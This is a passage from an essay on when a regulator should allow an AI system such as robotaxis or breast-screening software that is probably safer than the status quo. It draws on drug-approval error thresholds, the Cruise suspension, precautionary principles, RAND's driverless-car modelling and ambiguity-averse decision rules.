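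Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, objected that a government's special duties don't make murders it fails to deter equivalent to executions. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* develops a fuller reply, which separates doing harm from acting. A motorist who has swerved onto the pavement and kills a pedestrian because he doesn't turn the wheel does harm by failing to act. So although governments are always acting, it doesn't follow that they are always doing harm. A duty to protect people doesn't remove the distinction between doing and allowing harm either, because it also gives the protector an extra reason not to hurt them. A bodyguard, for example, fails in her duty by punching her employer as well as by letting someone else punch him.

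I find no way for this reply to rescue the case against robotaxis, however, because a regulator that licenses one doesn't run anybody over.

*Doing, Allowing, and the State* holds that failing to prohibit something is not enough to count as authorising it. On that view, a regulator allows the deaths that robotaxis cause just as it allows those that licensed motorists cause. If a licence does count as authorisation, it does so for both robotaxis and motorists. Either way, the regulator can compare the two death tolls directly, so the third premise is much easier to defend for a regulator than for a developer.

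In breast screening, the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it hardly matters. If a patient dies of a cancer that software or a radiologist missed, the disease killed her in either case. False alarms are the exception, because a health service that treats a healthy woman harms her itself.

A regulator can also take part in harm by banning something. Someone who ties your hands while another person attacks you shares the blame for your injuries, and a regulator that withholds a drug from a dying patient similarly stops her from trying to save herself. Defenders of such restrictions usually reply that they are fair if they make everyone safer overall. Researchers have tried to calculate whether drug restrictions do.

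### The two errors in drug approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, can approve a useless drug (a Type I error) or reject a good one (a Type II error). By convention, a trial should give a useless drug no more than a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from the free-market foundation FEE, argues that the FDA fears the first error more because newspapers can name its victims, while patients who die for lack of a good drug lie in "an invisible graveyard".

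In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what chance of approving a useless drug would minimise total harm. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has no good treatment, it was 23.9 to 27.8 per cent. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent. By this standard, the usual 2.5 per cent is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

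An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) sets out the method. A new drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and the two are equally likely. The harm to expect from a trial is

½ × (αN + n) × c₁ + ½ × (β + γn) × N × c₂.

Here N is the number of patients with the disease, n is the number who get the drug in the trial, α is the chance of approving a useless drug and β is the chance of rejecting a good one. The first half of the formula covers a useless drug. Its side effects, c₁, harm the trial patients in any case and the other patients if the FDA approves it. The second half covers a good drug. Patients lose it if the FDA rejects it, and they get it later if the trial is large. The constant γ sets how much harm that delay does. With 1,000 patients in each arm of the trial, the delay does 4 per cent as much harm as rejecting the drug altogether.

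Side effects score 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). The severity of the disease, c₂, comes from national figures on death and disability. A stricter pass mark lowers α but raises β, while a bigger trial can lower both but takes longer. The best combinations for five of the 25 diseases they studied are:

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each arm | Chance of approving a useless drug | Chance of approving a good drug |
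|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| Leukaemia | 0.21 | 1,724 | 6.4% | 98.4% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% | 98.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% |

For 20 of the 25 diseases, the best error rate is above 2.5 per cent. But minimising harm doesn't always mean approving drugs faster. A conventional trial with a 90 per cent chance of passing a good drug needs 1,345 patients in each arm, and the prostate cancer trial should be nearly twice that size. The conventional trial would be ideal only for a disease of severity 0.02 that affects about 17,500 people.

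The results are sensitive to how likely the FDA thinks a drug is to work before the trial. If that chance is 60 per cent instead of 50 for a pancreatic cancer drug, the best error rate jumps from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent, so more than half of useless drugs would pass. In the model, every drug also has the same side effects, which leaves out the unusually dangerous drugs that regulators worry about most. Nor does the model account for companies that might run weaker trials, or test worse drugs, once they knew the bar was lower.

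Its main lesson, that the right amount of evidence depends on how much harm continues during the wait, still applies to AI. In the running example, wrongly rejecting the system results in 40 avoidable deaths a year, and wrongly accepting it results in 30. A regulator who starts with a probability of 0.7 that the system is better should deploy it unless new evidence favours the opposite conclusion by more than about three to one.

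Drug regulators haven't adopted this approach. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that the FDA has several programmes to speed up drugs for serious conditions, but doesn't mention changing the statistical threshold when it describes them. In 2026 the agency issued guidance on Bayesian trials, which can combine new data with earlier information. According to the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first design method the agency proposes is to calibrate these trials to the Type I error rate.

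### Cruise and the danger of a backlash

Early deployment can backfire if an accident turns the public or regulators against the technology. Templeton accepts this, and his purely utilitarian rule favours whatever speeds up deployment only "as long as bad PR from incidents does not slow progress more".

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, is the obvious test case. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes a crash in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian on a crossing, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran the pedestrian over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

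Cruise met state officials the next day and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped, but didn't tell them that the car had moved again. The department learned that from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

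Cruise grounded its entire fleet within days (Fortune, 2023). It had been preparing to expand to several more American cities and Japan. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding.

The backlash ended Cruise's programme, but the adoption of driverless cars continued. The suspension didn't apply to Waymo, as KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reported at the time. The Los Angeles Times (2023) quoted a legal expert who expected closer scrutiny of other companies, but also reported that Waymo planned to enter new cities. Less than three years later, Waymo was driving about 50 million miles a quarter. It might have grown faster without the Cruise crash, or more slowly if Cruise had remained a competitor.

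Cruise's conduct after the crash matters as much as the crash. A human driver had struck the pedestrian first, and Cruise might have kept its permit, or regained it sooner, if it had disclosed everything. The case is therefore better evidence against deployment by a company that regulators can't trust than against early deployment in general.

Even a small chance of a backlash can offset much of the expected gain from deploying early. Suppose that deploying a year early in the running example brings a 10 per cent chance of an outcry that keeps the system out of use for five years. If the system is in fact better, 40 more people die in each of those years than if it were in use. The expected loss is 0.7 × 0.1 × 5 × 40, or 14 lives, compared with the 19 that a year of early deployment is expected to save. If the chance of an outcry were about 14 per cent, the expected loss would cancel the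 gain.

### Three versions of the precautionary principle

Critics of early deployment often appeal to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. It developed out of German environmental policy in the 1970s. Its defenders point to dangers such as asbestos, where governments waited for proof of harm until it was too late to prevent much of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes many versions, of which three matter most here:

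- A weak version appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it.
- A strong version calls for regulating anything that might endanger people or the environment, however thin the evidence and however high the cost.
- A version that shifts the burden of proof appears in the Wingspread statement, which a meeting of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998. The people who propose an activity must show that it is safe, and the public doesn't have to show that it is dangerous.

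The weak version of the precautionary principle gives only limited support to waiting. It allows a regulator to restrict robotaxis before anyone has proved them dangerous. But human driving is also a serious threat, so under the same principle, uncertainty is no reason to postpone robotaxis if they are a cost-effective way to reduce that threat. Sunstein and Vermeule applied this reasoning to the death penalty and called it a "mirror-image precautionary principle".

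A more practical advantage of shifting the burden of proof is that it gives developers a reason to collect and publish evidence of safety. A developer that can operate until somebody proves harm may prefer not to look for it. Under this rule, withholding information would count against a company. Most of Waymo's competitors publish too little about their mileage for outsiders to calculate a crash rate, and Cruise withheld the most important part of a video.

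Defenders of the precautionary rule usually ask for proof up to some threshold, not for certainty, so the burden of proof need not be impossibly heavy. They still have to say where the threshold should be, and the Wingspread statement doesn't specify one.

### Sunstein's objection and Steel's answer

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein objects that the strong version gives no guidance. Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids creating risks forbids everything. In the running example, it rules out both deployment, which might kill 30 more people a year, and waiting, which would probably mean 40 lives lost a year.

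Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they worry more about unfamiliar dangers than familiar ones. A death caused by a robotaxi therefore troubles them more, as a new kind of loss, than another death caused by a drunk driver, which seems normal.

Some defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold. They say that most versions apply only to serious threats, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. This reply works well for a polluting chemical whose main benefit is a cheaper product, but less well for medical AI or robotaxis, where people may die either way, possibly in similar numbers.

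The philosopher Daniel Steel gives a better answer in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. A usable version of the principle has to specify a harm, how strong the evidence for it must be, and a precaution to take. It must also be proportional, which according to *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* means consistent and efficient. A version is consistent if it doesn't also recommend against its own precaution, and efficient if it favors precautions with smaller downsides. To build one, the decision-maker sets a safety target and then chooses the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

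Applied to the running example, the method gives definite advice, but the advice depends on the target:

- Suppose the target is at most 110 deaths a year, and any plausible threat to it calls for action. Full deployment might kill 130 people, so the principle forbids it. Waiting kills 100, so the principle doesn't forbid waiting. But deploying the system to a third of the population also meets the target, since it would kill at most 110, and it is expected to save about six lives a year compared with waiting. If lost lives count as a cost, efficiency favours this limited deployment.
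- Suppose instead that the target is at most 70 deaths a year. Waiting is certain to miss it, and full deployment might. A standard of mere plausibility would forbid both, so consistency calls for a stricter one, such as "more likely than not". Only waiting fails that test, and the principle recommends deployment.

Steel therefore has an answer to the charge of paralysis, but that answer depends mostly on the choice of target, which has to be defended on other grounds. A target of exactly 100 would forbid giving the system to even one person in a thousand, because even that might cause slightly more deaths than the status quo.

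### How much proof to ask for

Even given these objections, a regulator can't treat waiting as the safe choice by default. It has to count the deaths that continue under the status quo, and it has less reason than a developer to discount them. The developer has a stronger duty not to cause harm, so it should want its system to be clearly safer than people before deploying it.

The precautionary side can still claim that the developer should supply the evidence, even when the harm caused by delay is counted. The drug calculation suggests that the developer should always have to prove its case, but with less evidence when the status quo is deadlier. A system for a disease that kills most patients could then enter use on evidence that would be too weak for a system that replaces an already safe practice.

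This compromise assumes that people could still correct a mistake. If they might not be able to, waiting has an option value that the yearly death tolls leave out. An irrecoverable failure would also defeat the fourth premise completely, because nobody would be left to adopt a safer system. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's narrower precautionary principle, discussed in a later section, is meant for such threats.

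## Robust decision making and the RAND study of driverless cars

Templeton's estimate of the harm from delay depends on one guess about how quickly driverless cars will spread. Researchers at RAND worked through 500 possible futures without picking one as the most likely. Their method, robust decision making, dates from around 2000, and planners have used it for long-range problems such as water supply and climate policy.

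Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed robust decision making for decisions under "deep uncertainty". People face deep uncertainty when they don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how probable the possible outcomes are, or how good or bad each outcome would be. Deep uncertainty includes ambiguity and also disputes about models and values.

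### How the method works

An analysis begins with four lists. For driverless cars, they might look like this:

- The options are things the decision-maker can do, such as setting the safety standard that a car must meet before anyone can buy it.
- The uncertainties are things outside the decision-maker's control, such as how quickly people give up their old cars.
- The models connect the options and uncertainties to results, for example by calculating deaths from miles driven and crash rates.
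- The measures are the standards by which people will judge the results, such as total road deaths by 2070. Different groups can use different ones.

A computer then calculates how each option would perform in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with its own combination of assumptions. The analysts look for what the failures have in common, revise the option to deal with it, and run the calculation again. They want a robust option, one that does acceptably well in many futures even if it is not the best in any of them.

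*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how robust decision making worked at the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California. The agency's 25-year plan relied on much more groundwater and recycled water but did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures. In about 120 of them, the plan and any water shortages cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency's best estimate.

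Those failures happened only when three things occurred together: rainfall dropped by at least 10 per cent, less of the rain soaked into the region's aquifers, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. RAND then tested a version with the same early steps, but with a review every five years and further action if supply fell too far behind demand. This cut failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency adopted this version and added more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which cut failures to 25. Even customers who doubted climate change could support the plan, because nobody had to agree on how likely a drier future was.

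### Starting from the plan instead of the forecast

Analysts usually settle on one best estimate of the probabilities and then choose the option with the highest expected value. Lempert and colleagues accept that this works well when forecasts are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, people tend either to argue about the forecast or to trust it too much. In robust decision making, analysts instead start with a plan and ask what would have to be true for it to be a mistake.

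In 2007, the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers that covered terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND used robust decision making to vary 17 uncertain quantities across thousands of runs, and found that the two that mattered most were the chance of a very large attack and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay. If Congress paid almost any share of those losses, the guarantee saved taxpayers money.

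In the running example, working backwards means finding the minimum probability that the system is better at which deployment makes sense. That threshold is about 0.43, so two experts who put the probability at 0.5 and 0.9 don't need to settle their disagreement.

### Five hundred futures

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves asked how safe driverless cars should be before Americans can buy them. They compared three rules, which would allow sales once the cars were 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average human driver.

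Kalra and Groves (2017) describe the model they used in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. The user supplies assumptions about how much people drive, how much safer ordinary cars become, how quickly driverless cars spread and improve, and whether owners can upgrade cars they have already bought. The model doesn't predict any of these, but uses them to calculate yearly deaths with and without driverless cars.

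Over 15 years, early release saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the futures, according to the passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). Over 30 years it did so in every future, often by more than half a million lives, though the smallest differences were close to zero.

RAND published two of the scenarios in detail:

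| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, against the average human driver | 10 per cent safer | Nearly perfect |
| Year when the cars are nearly perfect (about 90 per cent safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80 per cent of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The late cars spread faster because buyers trust them more, but ten years' faster adoption doesn't make up for a start 20 years later.

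Most of the difference comes from the earlier start rather than from the years when the cars are only slightly safer than people. Suppose the early cars' share of driving rises in a straight line, their safety does the same until 2035, and the United States would otherwise have about 40,000 road deaths a year. The cars would then save about 57,000 lives by 2035, well under a tenth of the total. Nearly all the other savings assume that the cars become almost perfect and that most people eventually use them.

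The results also depend on an assumption about how much people travel. A car that is 10 per cent safer per mile kills as many people as before if its owner travels 11 per cent further, which might easily happen if passengers can work or sleep on the way. The model allows for extra travel, and this may be one reason why early release did better in almost every future in the short run, but not all.

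### Backlash and the tie to industry

Kalra and Groves didn't recommend selling the cars as soon as they were slightly better than people. Kalra told RAND that a crash involving even a fairly safe car might cause a backlash that could "grind the industry to a halt", and that the right standard was probably somewhere in between. *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* (Said, 2017) quotes Groves as fearing that the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years". The model has no separate input for a backlash and leaves out the possibility that hackers take over the cars.

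Groves's fear is a weak reason for a very long wait. If cars released in 2020 caused a 20-year freeze, they would return in 2040, when the late scenario starts anyway. A short wait is easier to defend. In the two published scenarios, a 20-year delay leads to 520,000 more deaths, or an average of 26,000 a year. At that rate, waiting five years would lead to 130,000 more deaths, which would be worthwhile if it removed a more than 25 per cent chance of a 20-year freeze. Waymo was able to carry on when Cruise lost its permit, so a freeze of the whole industry may be less likely than it seemed in 2017.

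RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a start-up developing autonomous vehicles, and had been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, which became Waymo. It said that neither he nor those companies had influenced the work. RAND paid for the study with donations and its own income, and outside experts reviewed it. Readers can also change the model's main assumptions in an online version, so the family connection matters less than it would if nobody could check the result. Readers should look most closely at which futures the study included.

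### Adding futures in which the system is worse

All three rules specify how much safer than human drivers the cars are when they go on sale, so none of the futures begins with more dangerous cars. The study therefore helps a regulator who knows the cars are safer decide how much safer is enough, but a regulator who thinks they are only *probably* safer faces a different decision.

In practice, nobody could have known that a new car was 10 per cent safer. Kalra told Said that no one yet knew how to demonstrate that level of safety, and proving such a small reduction in deaths would take tens of billions of miles of driving.

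A rule that allows sales of cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers would therefore, in practice, allow sales when the *best estimate* is that they are 10 per cent safer. If such estimates are typically off by 20 percentage points in either direction, there is about a 30 per cent chance that the cars are less safe than people, almost exactly the chance in the running example. Harvey Rosenfield, founder of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, had this possibility in mind when he called the promised safety gains "simply speculation" in 2017.

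Suppose an analyst tests the running example only in futures where the system kills between 60 and 90 people a year. Deployment beats waiting in all of them. Once the analyst adds a future with 130 deaths, deployment is no longer certain to be better, and the next step is to look for a plan that copes with both. The table shows total deaths over ten years for four plans:

| Plan | If the system is better | If the system is worse |
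|---|---|---|
| Deploy and never withdraw | 600 | 1,300 |
| Deploy, then withdraw after a year if it is worse | 600 | 1,030 |
| Run a conclusive one-year trial, then deploy if it is better | 640 | 1,000 |
| Wait ten years | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The option to withdraw the system makes deployment much easier to justify. Without it, deployment has a lower expected toll than ten years of waiting only if the probability that the system is better exceeds 43 per cent. That threshold falls to 7 per cent if the system can be withdrawn after one year, and to 27 per cent if withdrawal takes five. One year of full deployment would provide enough evidence to decide whether to withdraw, because a toll of 60 deaths is unlikely to be mistaken for one of 130.

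But deployment has this advantage over waiting only if nothing is learned during the wait. If a small trial could show within a year whether the system is safer, deployment would save 40 lives in the good case and lose 30 in the bad one, and the threshold would return to 43 per cent. Such a trial is realistic for a medical system, since researchers can randomly assign patients, though the Swedish trial shows that even 106,000 women may be too few for a firm answer. Nobody can establish whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths without a very large fleet on the road.

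The same reasoning applies to the early-release scenario. Suppose the cars started out 30 per cent more dangerous than human drivers but still became nearly perfect by 2035. Under the straight-line assumptions, they would save about 45,000 lives by 2035 instead of 57,000, so a bad start would hardly affect the total of 1.1 million. Templeton relied on the same effect when he defended reckless early deployment.

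A car that was 30 per cent worse and never improved would be far more harmful. It would cause about 120 extra deaths in its first year on sale, and about 2,400 a year by the tenth, when it would account for a fifth of all driving. The problem would show up early in the statistics, since the cars would kill over 500 people in the first year where human drivers would have killed about 400. The case for early release would then depend on whether a government could get privately owned cars off the road, or make their manufacturers fix them, once people had started to rely on them. The RAND model has no input for a government's ability to do this.

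### Whether the cars needed mass sales to improve

Kalra and Groves's second argument for early release was that the cars would learn from driving. Developers in 2017 had only small test fleets, with safety drivers behind the wheel. If ordinary people bought the cars, the cars would cover many more miles in more varied conditions, and the software would improve faster. Waiting could match early release only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which *The Enemy of Good* dismisses as implausible.

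Something close to it has since happened. Waymo's fleet grew from 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 to 4,488 in November, according to the forecasting service FutureSearch. The vehicles drive about 6 million miles a week, or about one in every 10,000 miles that Americans drive. Yet Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would satisfy the 75 per cent rule if regulators applied it to injuries on the streets where the cars operate.

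No company reached that point by selling cars to the public. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, point out in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that developers have mostly put fully driverless technology into commercial fleets such as taxis and trucks, whereas airbags and seat belts went into ordinary cars. A company that owns its cars can choose where they drive, update them all and take them off the road. None of the three rules in the RAND study describes this kind of release.

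Despite Waymo's success, developers may not be able to learn everything from a small fleet. Waymo's record comes mainly from city streets in places with little snow, and it isn't yet enough to tell how often the cars kill people. Wider use can reveal faults that testing missed, as it did with airbags. Early airbags endangered some passengers, such as those sitting in the wrong position, and manufacturers improved the designs after airbags were on sale. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags had killed 320 people in the United States by the start of 2009 and saved about 50,000 by 2017.

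If the software can learn most of what it needs from a few thousand taxis, a strict rule for private sales would lead to fewer deaths than Kalra and Groves thought. If the taxis made the cars nearly perfect by 2030, for example, a 90 per cent rule would delay private sales by ten years instead of 20. At 26,000 lives a year, that would halve the loss to about 260,000.

That is still a very large loss. A small fleet may be enough for learning, but it can't save many people. Waymo estimates that over all its miles up to June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Crashes injured about 2.4 million people in the United States in 2015. The evidence since 2017 therefore supports releasing a small, closely supervised fleet early and expanding it rapidly if its record is good. It gives less support to selling the cars to everyone as soon as they are slightly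 better than human drivers.

### What counts as good enough

Analysts who use robust decision making often recommend a rule called robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) explains it as deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. The paper proposes this rule as a replacement for maximising expected value when the probabilities are very uncertain.

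Philosophers paid little attention to the rule until Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examined it in detail. They think it appeals to people because the policy that looks best on one estimate of the probabilities may be disastrous on another that the evidence doesn't rule out. In his work on climate change, the philosopher John Broome instead advises people to make the best estimates they can and maximise expected value anyway.

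The rule looks for options that are good enough rather than the one that comes out best most often. Mogensen and Thorstad defend this with a comparison to voting. Suppose that deploying robotaxis comes out best on 60 per cent of the plausible probability estimates and waiting on 40 per cent. If someone divides deployment into two almost identical plans, each may come out best on only 30 per cent, so waiting wins with 40 per cent even though nothing about the robotaxis has changed. Asking which options are good enough avoids this problem, because both versions of deployment can be good enough on the same estimate.

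Someone still has to define "good enough", and in the running example the result depends on the definition. Lempert and colleagues usually define the term by regret. If a regret of up to 35 deaths a year is acceptable, deployment is the only option that passes in both futures, but under a fixed limit of 110 deaths a year, waiting is the only one that passes in both.

Lempert and colleagues chose regret because decision-makers don't want to look foolish later for having missed a better option. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed limit, partly because adding an option can change the regret of the others. They also argue that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, no decision would involve regret, but the warming would still be a catastrophe.

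### Whether the choice of futures hides probabilities

A more basic objection is that the method depends on probabilities after all. An analyst has to count futures to say that one option does well in more of them than another, and the count depends on which futures are on the list. Suppose an analyst tests the running example with yearly tolls of 60, 70, 80 and so on up to 130. Deployment beats waiting in four futures, ties in one and loses in three. If the list continues to 160, deployment loses in six and waiting looks more robust, although nobody has learned anything about the system.

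Counting each future once has much the same effect as giving them all equal probability. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the researchers who proposed an early version of the rule in 1972 said it gave the same answers as expected value with equal probabilities, provided that every outcome was rated only as acceptable or unacceptable. This is awkward for people who adopted the method because they thought the evidence was too weak to support any particular set of probabilities.

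One possible way out is to compare sets of probabilities instead of futures. If one expert puts the chance that the system is better at 0.9 and another at 0.4, the regulator can check how each option performs under both estimates. But a regulator who thinks each expert equally likely to be right should use the average, 0.65, which is a single probability again. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this problem decades ago.

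Mogensen and Thorstad tentatively reply that perhaps neither expert is right, because the evidence is too vague to support any exact figure. The weights would then describe how much of the plausible range favours an option, rather than the chance that a particular estimate is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure that this will persuade people. The reply also doesn't help an analyst who counts futures, as the RAND study did for its short-run result, because exactly one future will happen.

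A more practical defence is that nobody has to count scenarios to use the method. Lempert and his co-workers write that it "does not determine the best strategy" and is meant to show decision-makers the main trade-offs. In the terrorism insurance case, the analysts showed Congress which assumptions would change the answer and left its members to judge how plausible those assumptions were. This is probably the method's best use, though the members still needed some view of what was likely before they could vote. It is hard to test whether the method leads to better long-term decisions, because most of the results are still decades away.

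The long-run result for driverless cars avoids the counting problem. Early release did at least as well in all 500 futures, so it would be the better choice whatever probabilities anyone gave them. But leaving a future off the list has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and the list had no future in which the cars went on sale and turned out to be more dangerous than human drivers.

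## Ambiguity aversion: preferring known risks to unknown ones

When experts disagree about how likely an AI system is to be better than the status quo, a regulator may choose the status quo simply because its death toll is familiar. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. When two options look equally good, people tend to choose the one whose probabilities they know. This motive for waiting is distinct from reluctance to cause deaths and fear of backlash, and economists disagree about whether it is a good reason to wait.

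### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was an analyst at RAND when he published the standard example. In the version that Machina and Siniscalchi analyse in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (2013), an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in proportions that nobody knows. Someone will draw one ball, and people make two choices between bets that pay $100:

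| Choice | Bet wins if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| First | red | 1/3 |
| First | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Second | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Second | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second. Their first bet suggests that they think red is more likely than black. Adding yellow to both bets shouldn't change that, so they should also prefer red or yellow to black or yellow. Instead they choose the opposite, as if black were more likely than red. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but both times they pick the bet with known odds.

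Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, thought that people prefer known risks deliberately. In his view, many of them act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, without actually expecting the worst. When he tried his problems on leading theorists, some kept to the standard axioms of rational choice, others broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto", and Leonard Savage, who had written the axioms, also broke them.

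Later experimenters found the same aversion in business owners, trade union leaders and insurance underwriters, but people don't always avoid ambiguity. Machina and Siniscalchi describe several experiments in which people disliked ambiguity when a loss was unlikely and welcomed it when a loss was likely, since not knowing the probability then let them hope. In one, attitudes switched when the chance of loss was about a half. A patient who will probably die on the existing treatment may therefore prefer a new one with unknown odds, while people who are already fairly safe may not.

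### Judging an option by its worst probability

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known rule for such choices, which economists call maxmin expected utility, or maxmin for short. They suggested that a person facing the urn has "too little information to form a prior", meaning a single probability to start from, so she considers a set of probabilities. She calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the set and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

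In the urn example, a person following maxmin values a bet on black as if there were no black balls, and a bet on red or yellow as if there were no yellow ones. They therefore prefer red (a 1/3 chance of winning) to black (0), and black or yellow (2/3) to red or yellow (1/3), as people usually do.

Maxmin is less extreme than minimising the worst possible death toll, because it uses the worst *probability* in the set rather than the worst outcome. It is the same as minimising expected harm if the set contains only one probability, and the same as minimising the worst possible toll if the set contains every probability from 0 to 1.

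In the running example, let *p* be the probability that the system is better than the status quo. The expected toll of full deployment is

60*p* + 130(1 − *p*) = 130 − 70*p* deaths a year,

which is below 100 whenever *p* is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Suppose the regulator can't settle on one value of *p*:

- If *p* could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, the worst expected toll is 130 − 35 = 95 deaths, and a regulator who follows maxmin deploys.
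- If *p* could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9, the worst expected toll is 130 − 21 = 109 deaths, and the same regulator waits.

This kind of ambiguity aversion therefore blocks deployment only when the range of plausible probabilities extends below 3/7, so a regulator can be very unsure about a system and still deploy it.

One weakness of the rule is that the top of the range doesn't affect the decision. A regulator who is waiting would keep waiting even if new evidence raised it from 0.9 to 0.99. A single pessimist can also determine the outcome. If 19 experts say 0.9 and one says 0.4, and the regulator considers all of them credible, the worst expected toll is 102 deaths and she waits.

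### Less pessimistic rules

Some rules give the worst probability extra weight without ignoring the rest. The simplest takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected tolls. With *p* between 0.3 and 0.9, these are 109 and 67 deaths, so a regulator waits only if she gives the worst case more than 79 per cent of the weight. Ellsberg's rule averages the worst case with the best estimate of *p*, weighting the estimate more heavily the more the person trusts it. If the best estimate is 0.7, the regulator deploys unless her confidence in it falls below about a third.

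In the smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, a person decides how plausible each possible probability is, calculates the expected toll under each, and makes the high tolls count for more before averaging them. Suppose the regulator thinks that *p* is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. The expected tolls are then 109 and 67 deaths, and their plain average is 88. If she squares the tolls before averaging and takes the square root of the result, deployment looks as bad as a certain 90.5 deaths. She would have to use almost the eighth power, instead of the square, before waiting looked better.

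This table shows the yearly toll that each rule assigns to full deployment. The figure for waiting is always 100.

| Rule | *p* between 0.5 and 0.9 | *p* between 0.3 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 95 | 109 |
| Equal weight on the worst and best cases | 81 | 88 |
| Ellsberg's rule, with half the weight on an estimate of 0.7 | 88 | 95 |
| Smooth model, squaring the tolls at the two ends of the range | 82 | 90.5 |

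Only maxmin with the wider range favours waiting. So anyone who opposes deployment because of ambiguity has to defend both a low minimum for the range and a very cautious decision rule.

### Refusing free information

Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, gave an early argument that Ellsberg's choices are irrational. Someone who makes them should also prefer a coin toss between her two chosen bets to a coin toss between the two she rejected. But whatever colour is drawn, both coin tosses give her a 50 per cent chance of $100, so she has no reason to prefer either.

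The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, focus on what happens when new information arrives. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's own test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after somebody explains its implications. They think people who make Ellsberg's choices would fail this test.

Suppose a person following maxmin has bet on black or yellow, and someone then offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins. If it isn't, the chance of red is now somewhere between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is somewhere between 0 and 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so she will switch to the bet she originally rejected if she still can. If she foresees this, she will pay not to hear the answer.

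The same thing can happen with deployment. Suppose everyone agrees that the probability that the system is better is 0.7, but the system comes in two equally common versions. Experts think one version may be better than the other, but they don't know which. The probability for each version could be anything from 0.4 to 1, as long as the two average 0.7. A regulator who doesn't know which version she has will deploy it, with an expected toll of 81. If she learns which version it is, she has to consider the full range for that version. The worst expected toll is then 102, so she waits, whichever version it is. By her original standard, she would do better not to learn the version.

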